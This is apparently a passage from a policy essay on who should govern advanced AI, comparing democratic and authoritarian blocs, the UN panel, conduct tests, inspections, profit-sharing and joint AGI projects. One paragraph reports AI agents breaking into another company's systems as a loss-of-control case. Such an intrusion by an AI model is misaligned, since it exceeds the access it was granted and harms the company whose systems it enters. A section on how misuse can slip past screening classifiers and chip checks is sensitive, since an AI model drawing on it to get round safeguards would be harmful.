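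These proposals partly support the coalition Amodei wants, but with conditions he hasn't proposed. A coalition of democracies that denied a country chips could publish its evidence of danger, submit to an outside review and compensate the country if the evidence proved wrong. The United States has accepted nothing like this for its export controls. Buchanan and Keohane also make democratic consent a test of an institution's legitimacy, which is different from giving democracies an exclusive right to write its rules.

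Erman and Furendal apply a stricter standard in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They complain that people usually judge AI governance by its results, such as less biased software, and neglect how the rules were made. They argue that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, in which the people who live under the rules can take part as equals in shaping them. An expert body may carry out delegated tasks, but decisions about its basic aims need democratic authority. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

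Their standard may be too demanding, since hardly any international body meets it, and some unelected bodies do useful work that few people object to, such as coordinating air traffic. But it raises a problem for the strong form of the sixth premise. If elected governments have authority because people should have an equal say in the rules they live under, the same reason counts against letting Americans and Europeans make rules for Brazilians and Nigerians. Democratic values therefore can't easily justify ruling people who had no vote.

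### China's alternative

China's government makes a similar objection, but on behalf of states rather than people. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines" and forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back, and calls for developing countries to have a greater voice. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) likewise called the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's work on AI and even a UN advisory body "partial and often exclusionary", although China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

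In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to create it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, though it is not part of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it had 38 members by August and that China ratified the agreement in November.

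*29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organization's founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, a democracy. South Africa, also a democracy, is another founder, according to BRICS Africa Channel. Brazil, South Africa, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Ethiopia together have about 2.5 billion people, as many as all of Pax Silica. More than three-quarters of the people in these seven countries live under governments that V-Dem classes as authoritarian.

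Each member has one vote on the organisation's council, which is supposed to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. On paper, the other members could outvote China. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Sytnik (2026) calls the design formally equal but asks whether it will give most countries more technological power or simply extend China's influence. The organisation covers only civilian uses, so it wouldn't limit the military AI that worries China's neighbours.

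When each state has one vote, people in small states have more influence per person than people in large ones. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* distinguishes bodies that give each state one vote from those that weight votes. With one vote each, Laos has as much say as China, which has about 180 times as many people. If all countries voted with weights proportional to population, China and India would together hold 35% of the votes, and V-Dem classifies neither government as democratic.

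### Does China's universal language serve its own interests?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that writes technical standards makes it easier for its companies to export and more expensive for foreign rivals to compete. China also offers cheap models that anyone can download, so standards that suit those models would help to spread them. Wong and Fedasiuk add that Chinese rules treat safety primarily as regime security. For example, one Chinese government think tank included "sensitive politics", such as disputes over territory and history, in a safety test for AI models.

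Their evidence is stronger for China's domestic rules than for its global plans, because a country can censor its own chatbots without demanding that other countries do the same. They also write openly as advocates of American competitiveness, and they want the United States to join these negotiations to protect its interests. Both governments evidently expect to gain from the rules they prefer, which is a good reason to read their drafts carefully, but China's complaint about exclusion may still be true.

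A more basic weakness of the sovereignty principle is that it would give every government a say but let each one decide whether its people have any. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, in a paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026, asked countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and right to choose their own path. This principle protects Ghana from American or Chinese pressure, but it also protects the police in Xinjiang from foreign criticism, even though the Uyghurs had no part in choosing China's path.

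Neither bloc meets Buchanan and Keohane's condition on democratic consent for a body that makes global rules. Pax Silica includes 19 of 87 democracies. WAICO has 38 members, not all of them democracies, so more than 49 democracies are outside it. Both blocs can reasonably make rules for their own members, as long as the members were free to refuse. That freedom may be shrinking. According to Stanciuc, the US government was drafting a letter in August 2026 to tell 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both blocs. Kazakhstan and Singapore had already joined both.

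### Africa, India and Latin America

Many governments have hardly taken part in these negotiations. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all. Only G7 members could have belonged to all seven, because one was a G7 statement, but the organisers of several others could have included the 118.

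Poorer countries often ask for access to AI as well as a say in its rules. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, published in July 2024, calls on member states to develop national strategies and on foreign partners to help build African AI infrastructure. *The Janus-Face of Innovation* (Muğurtay, 2024) describes one source of resentment. Workers in Africa label images and correct answers to improve AI models, often for very low pay, and then face the same subscription prices as people in Europe for the best versions. They have an additional claim to be heard because they have contributed to the technology as well as being affected by it.

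Muğurtay still thinks it matters who supplies the technology. Democracies have journalists, campaigners and regulators who can expose abuse, and he fears that AI aid without conditions could help authoritarian governments watch their people. But Chinese systems are cheaper, and by one count 64 countries took part in 155 Chinese AI projects between 2000 and 2017. Appeals to democratic standards are unlikely to persuade a health ministry that can't afford products that meet them. Muğurtay wants richer countries to offer affordable technology along with cooperation on regulation.

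India has tried to avoid choosing between arguing for wide access to AI and joining a group of trusted partners. At the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, it promoted a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, in which "democratic" mostly means that many people can get computing power, data and models. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. In the same month, India joined Pax Silica, which gives it the status of a trusted partner.

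Latin America is divided. Brazil joined WAICO, while Argentina, Chile and four other countries joined Pax Silica. When Brazil hosted BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in July 2025, the group's leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. So the developing world has no single position that China or anyone else can represent. Some of these governments want the United States as a partner, some want an alternative to it, and several seem to want both.

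### What can the UN do?

The UN is the only body in which nearly every country already has a vote. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need to feel the panel understands their circumstances, but its scientists need freedom from governments to be credible.

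The panel has 40 experts from all regions. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected partly on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN the previous September that his government totally rejected centralised international control of AI. However, the panel only assesses evidence and can't order anyone to do anything.

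The panel announced its first thematic brief in a September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. The panel warns that a local failure of this kind could spread across borders, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If so, countries without AI laboratories have a stake in how American and Chinese companies test their models. The panel also has a problem of trust, because Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses.

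The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Next Web reports that the United States warned against heavy regulation there, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

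The Dialogue comes closest to giving everyone a hearing, but it makes no binding rules. If it did, the United States and China would probably be much less willing to attend, because the other 191 members could outvote them on how to build AI. The UN may therefore be a good place to find out what people object to, but a poor place to decide how quickly a company may train its next model.

### What do people in authoritarian states want?

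Surveys could partly replace the voice that authoritarian governments deny their people, but fear can distort the answers. More than 90% of Chinese respondents typically tell interviewers that they support the Communist Party. In a 2024 article in the China Quarterly, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick checked this figure with list experiments. In these experiments, researchers give everyone a list of harmless statements, add a sensitive one for a random half, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages shows how many people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing who they are. Measured this way, support for the party was between 50% and 70%, and Carter, Carter and Schick think even that may be too high.

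People can also support a ruling party without supporting its kind of rule. In the 39 African countries that Afrobarometer had surveyed by 2024, including many authoritarian ones, 66% of people preferred democracy to any other system and 78% rejected one-party rule. Jie Lu and Tianjian Shi found in 2015 that many Chinese people understand democracy as rule by wise leaders who care for the people, so support for "democracy" in surveys in China may not mean support for competitive elections.

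Fewer surveys ask who should make the rules for AI. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about three-quarters of respondents wanted international AI laws. The study included China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but it used online panels, which tend to miss poorer and older people. Also in 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Pew didn't survey China. In India, 89% trusted their own government.

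These results partly support both sides of the argument. Most of the Africans surveyed want elected government, and people in most of the countries Pew surveyed trust the United States more than China, though not by a wide margin. But in the median country, only a minority trust the United States. Far more trust their own government, including in some countries that V-Dem considers authoritarian.

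## What could replace a division between democracies and authoritarian states?

Governments could restrict countries based on their conduct, share the products of AI while withholding the technology used to make them, or offer benefits to any state that accepts inspection. They could also share the profits with everyone or build the most powerful systems together. All of these approaches would treat some authoritarian states better than a division by regime type would, and a few would treat some democracies worse. But none fully resolves the main worry about China, that its government might behave well only until its AI was strong enough to dominate others. The case for them is therefore stronger when applied to sharing medicines, providing access to models, and dealing with smaller states than to selling China frontier chips.

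### Judging states by what they do

A conduct test restricts a state or a buyer because of something it has done. For AI, the most relevant conduct is attacking other countries, using mass surveillance to persecute people, and refusing inspections that comparable states accept.

American export law already contains a rule based on a government's conduct rather than its form. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it would restrict foreign companies if their governments prevented American officials from checking how the companies used American goods. China had blocked such checks for about two years, but then let them resume, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese organisations off its list of unverified buyers.

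A vague test would catch almost everyone. Suppose instead that a state fails if, in the past five years, it has done any of these things:

- used force abroad, directly or through a militia, without a UN mandate or a good claim to self-defence
- used technology to track people for their politics or religion, with no independent court to stop it
- refused inspections that comparable states accept

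The table applies this test to four countries.

| Country | Democracy test (V-Dem) | Use of force | Surveillance | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fails | Passes narrowly: it puts pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines but has invaded neither | Fails, because of Xinjiang | Allows some checks on buyers of American goods, but no American inspection of its AI data centres |
| United Arab Emirates | Fails | Disputed: UN experts found credible evidence that it armed a militia in Sudan, which it denies | Probably fails, since it has spied on dissidents and jailed them | Passes so far: G42 accepted American security and reporting requirements |
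| India | Fails | Disputed: it struck Pakistan in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir | Unclear: police have tracked protesters, but courts can intervene | Untested |
| United States | Passes | Probably fails, because it seized Venezuela's president in January 2026 | Passes at home, but foreigners have little protection | Allows no Chinese inspection of its AI data centres |

A democracy test favours the United States and restricts China, the United Arab Emirates and India. A conduct test would restrict Chinese and Emirati security agencies and their suppliers, and perhaps particular police forces in India. A hospital in any of these countries could still buy AI services if it kept the police from using them. The United States would face limits on military AI, which no American-led coalition would impose.

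A test based on states' conduct needs an impartial judge, and there isn't one. The UN Security Council can't serve as that judge because the United States and China can both veto its decisions. A democracy test has a similar problem, but V-Dem and Freedom House already publish scores that no government controls. Researchers could publish conduct scores too, though arms shipments and spyware are harder to observe than elections.

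The strongest objection to a conduct test is that it judges governments only by what they have already done. If a lead in AI could become permanent, restricting a government after its first attack would be too late. This is a good reason to consider form of government as one piece of evidence when selling something as dangerous as frontier chips, but not when selling accounting software. However, a conduct test gives governments a more realistic way to qualify, because a ruler can shut down a surveillance programme without risking his hold on power, whereas free elections might remove him.

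### Separating civilian from military uses

A second alternative is to withhold military and surveillance capabilities from a state but let its people have AI's other products. How well this works depends on the method used to separate the two.

Hosted access keeps the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can check who its customers are, refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Amodei says Anthropic uses separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block help with biological weapons. In some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering customers. He says the main danger is step-by-step advice over weeks or months, so a classifier that occasionally misses a single fact can still be useful.

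Classifiers work best when dangerous requests look unusual, but many look ordinary. A request to sort 10,000 messages by the writer's mood could come from a phone company with angry customers or from secret police looking for disloyal citizens. To tell them apart, the developer would have to know who the customer is, and the customer might be using a front company. An army could also split a weapons project into pieces that each look like ordinary engineering.

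Chips need different checks, such as inspectors visiting a data centre to count them. A chip could also answer signals from a trusted server, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Checking location this way can expose smuggling, but it can't show whether a hospital lends its chips to the police at night.

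| Method | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with screening | Block known customers and recognisable requests | Spot every front company or harmless-looking part of a weapons project |
| Visits and location signals | Show that a buyer has moved or resold chips | Show what the chips are computing |
| Monitoring a data centre's activity | Reveal large training runs | Determine a run's purpose without examining the code and data |
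| Selling finished products | Keep nearly all military capability with the seller | Let the buyer develop its own products |

Even with these limits, monitoring could support a simple rule, such as letting a foreign data centre run existing models but not train new ones above a certain size.

Buyers can reasonably object that this arrangement would make them depend on a supplier that could cut them off. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 cut off even customers in allied democracies. Companies may also restrict access for commercial reasons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that limits meant to stop rivals from imitating a model could prevent uses with large social benefits. It proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. If several governments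 controlled such a body, no single government could switch off a clinic's model, but they would first have to agree on which customers to refuse.

### Benefits for any state that accepts inspection

Nuclear technology is the main precedent for offering benefits in return for safeguards. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors, including Iran, which was then a monarchy. The International Atomic Energy Agency has promoted civilian nuclear energy and inspected facilities since 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. Under the treaty, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed states promise in return to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with countries that comply with the safeguards.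 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sees one of the strongest precedents for AI in this arrangement, in which a treaty sets the commitments and an agency checks them.

India's first nuclear test showed the weakness of promises without inspection. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but no international inspectors monitored the reactor. In May 1974 India, which had never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful explosion. India was a democracy when it received the reactor, so a rule that only required recipients to be democracies would have allowed the transfer. Requiring inspections might have prevented the misuse.

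Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. But in 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main restrictions. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept its weapons and regained access to foreign nuclear technology. Other states could reasonably conclude that a valuable partner can reject the bargain and eventually get its benefits.

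The wider record is mixed, though better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. In 2009 the UAE, an authoritarian state, accepted stricter limits than the treaty requires by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it benefited in return when a South Korean company built it four power reactors. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the NPT, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

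Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes have rarely built weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. If both are right, sharing the technology makes a weapons programme more tempting but also easier for others to detect and punish.

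An AI agreement could offer chips, hosted models or help with data centres to any state that accepted inspections and safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that use benefits to attract countries not at the AI frontier. It also describes a penalty for staying out, under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Unless the agreement exempted medicines, these restrictions would again harm patients because of their governments' decisions.

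AI is also harder to inspect than uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. No such measurement exists for a model that can help with both vaccines and weapons, and a thief can copy the model onto a drive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this difficulty among the main criticisms of the nuclear comparison, along with disagreement about AI's risks and the claim that the IAEA has failed. It points out that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors and became extensive later. AI inspectors could similarly begin with the largest data centres, because these are much harder to hide than a file.

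Enforcement is a more serious problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself. An AI agency with the same powers could restrain Saudi Arabia much more easily than the United States or China, which could veto any penalty. The agency might also repeat the NPT's inequality, since five countries kept their nuclear weapons under the treaty and have never completed the disarmament it calls for. Poorer states may be reluctant to accept another agreement to give up a technology that the strongest countries keep.

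### Sharing the gains without political conditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A citizen of China or Saudi Arabia would therefore have the same claim to benefit as a citizen of Norway.

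O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a way to put this into practice. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The payments depend on the company's profits before tax as a share of the world's total economic output, and they work like income tax brackets:

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
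|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume that world output is $268 trillion. It would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or almost 10% of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

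The payments would be small at today's profits. With world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion would owe $800 million. The 20% rate would begin only at profits of $1.2 trillion a year. The low payments before then are meant to get the company used to paying and to make it harder for the company to deny later that it had agreed to pay.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the windfall clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. A company that rich might also be able to ignore the contract. In *The Windfall Clause*, a talk on the same proposal, O'Keefe acknowledged that keeping such companies under the law is an unsolved problem. He also said the clause covers AI's benefits but not who controls AI.

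It would also be difficult to pay people who live under authoritarian governments. The 2020 proposal leaves open whether the money should go equally to each state, equally to each person, or to poorer countries first. Payments to governments would enrich dictators much as oil sales do. Payments to people's phones would avoid some of this, but a government could tax or block them, or demand a list of recipients. The distributor would probably need to require governments to treat recipients fairly, which is a condition on their conduct but not on how their countries choose rulers.

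More recent work is clearer about what sharing without political conditions should exclude. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but that the world should restrict uses that threaten human rights, such as more extensive surveillance by authoritarian states. The paper contrasts obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. A family of London surgeons kept the forceps secret for more than a century, and many people died as a result. Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt without paying royalties, and the belt has since saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone. Powerful AI models are harder to share than seat belts because they come with capabilities that the giver would want to withhold, such as monitoring dissidents.

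Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that sharing the benefits of AI can resemble foreign aid, with the United States and China using it to win influence while poorer countries remain dependent. They suggest that countries such as India use the size of their markets to demand access to advanced models and the means to build their own. This would give India more control than payments would, but small countries have much less to bargain with.

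### Building powerful AI together

Several governments could also develop the most powerful AI systems jointly, so that no single country controlled them. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model because AI's main uses will probably be commercial. Intelsat was an international organisation founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system.

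The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but leaders of all the founding countries would have switches to shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that no country could take it for itself.

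The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six founders.

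The requirement that six founders agree would probably restrain the United States more than the two-thirds rule, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds alone but would still need the agreement of five other founders.

Non-members with any form of government could be in good standing if they did not conduct large training runs without permission or commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, they would get cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and every non-founder qualified, Ghana would receive about $500 million, or $14 per person. The good-standing rule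 tests conduct, but it is lopsided because it ignores attacks on non-members. Countries that failed the test would lose all AI-related trade, presumably including medicines.

MacAskill thinks a coalition would be less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because each member would insist on protection from the others. He admits that his list of founding members is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give other countries a real say. A coalition would also be slower than an American project, and more governments would have to keep its secrets.

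He suggests that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier AI companies, form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States. For example, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, and the group could threaten to build its own "Airbus for AGI". These countries have some leverage, but it is limited because most of them rely on the United States for defence. They would have to believe that an American monopoly on AI was more dangerous than a dispute with the United States.

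China is the hardest problem for the plan. MacAskill would invite it to join and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make joining easier, but China would have to give up its own frontier training in exchange for a minority of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two competing projects to build superintelligence might not coexist as safely as two satellite networks could.

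### What would a defender of the entente strategy accept?

Amodei's essays show where someone who wants democracies to lead in AI could compromise. In January 2026 he argued that some uses of powerful AI, including large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda, may deserve to count as crimes against humanity, a standard that would apply to every government. He also saw some case for large data centres in less democratic countries if companies from democracies controlled them, but he advised caution about very large ones. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but made an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

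Amodei is much less flexible about chips for China. He would refuse to sell them even if powerful AI were much further away, because he thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. In June he also wanted the disadvantages of staying outside the coalition to be clear, which is hard to reconcile with sharing everything unconditionally. In the table, a defender's replies to each alternative are inferred from these positions.

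| Alternative | Would probably accept | Would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Judging conduct | A ban on AI-powered repression, and membership for authoritarian states that comply | Frontier chips for China after a few years of good behaviour |
| Separating uses | Finished medicines and screened access to models | Chips or model weights that the Chinese government could take over |
| Benefits for safeguards | Inspections, shared safety rules and a deal with China on biological weapons | Chips for China as the reward |
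| Sharing without conditions | Medicines for everyone and perhaps a share of extreme profits | Giving up all economic benefits as a bargaining tool |
| Joint development | Shared chips, research and defence among democracies | A Chinese share in controlling the models, or a foreign veto over national AI policy |

Defenders would disagree about the last refusal. Amodei wants coalition members to keep full authority over their own affairs, whereas the founding members in MacAskill's proposal would give up the right to train frontier models alone. But Amodei doubts that any government or company can safely have full control of AI, and a foreign veto is one of the few checks that a future American president couldn't remove by replacing officials at home.
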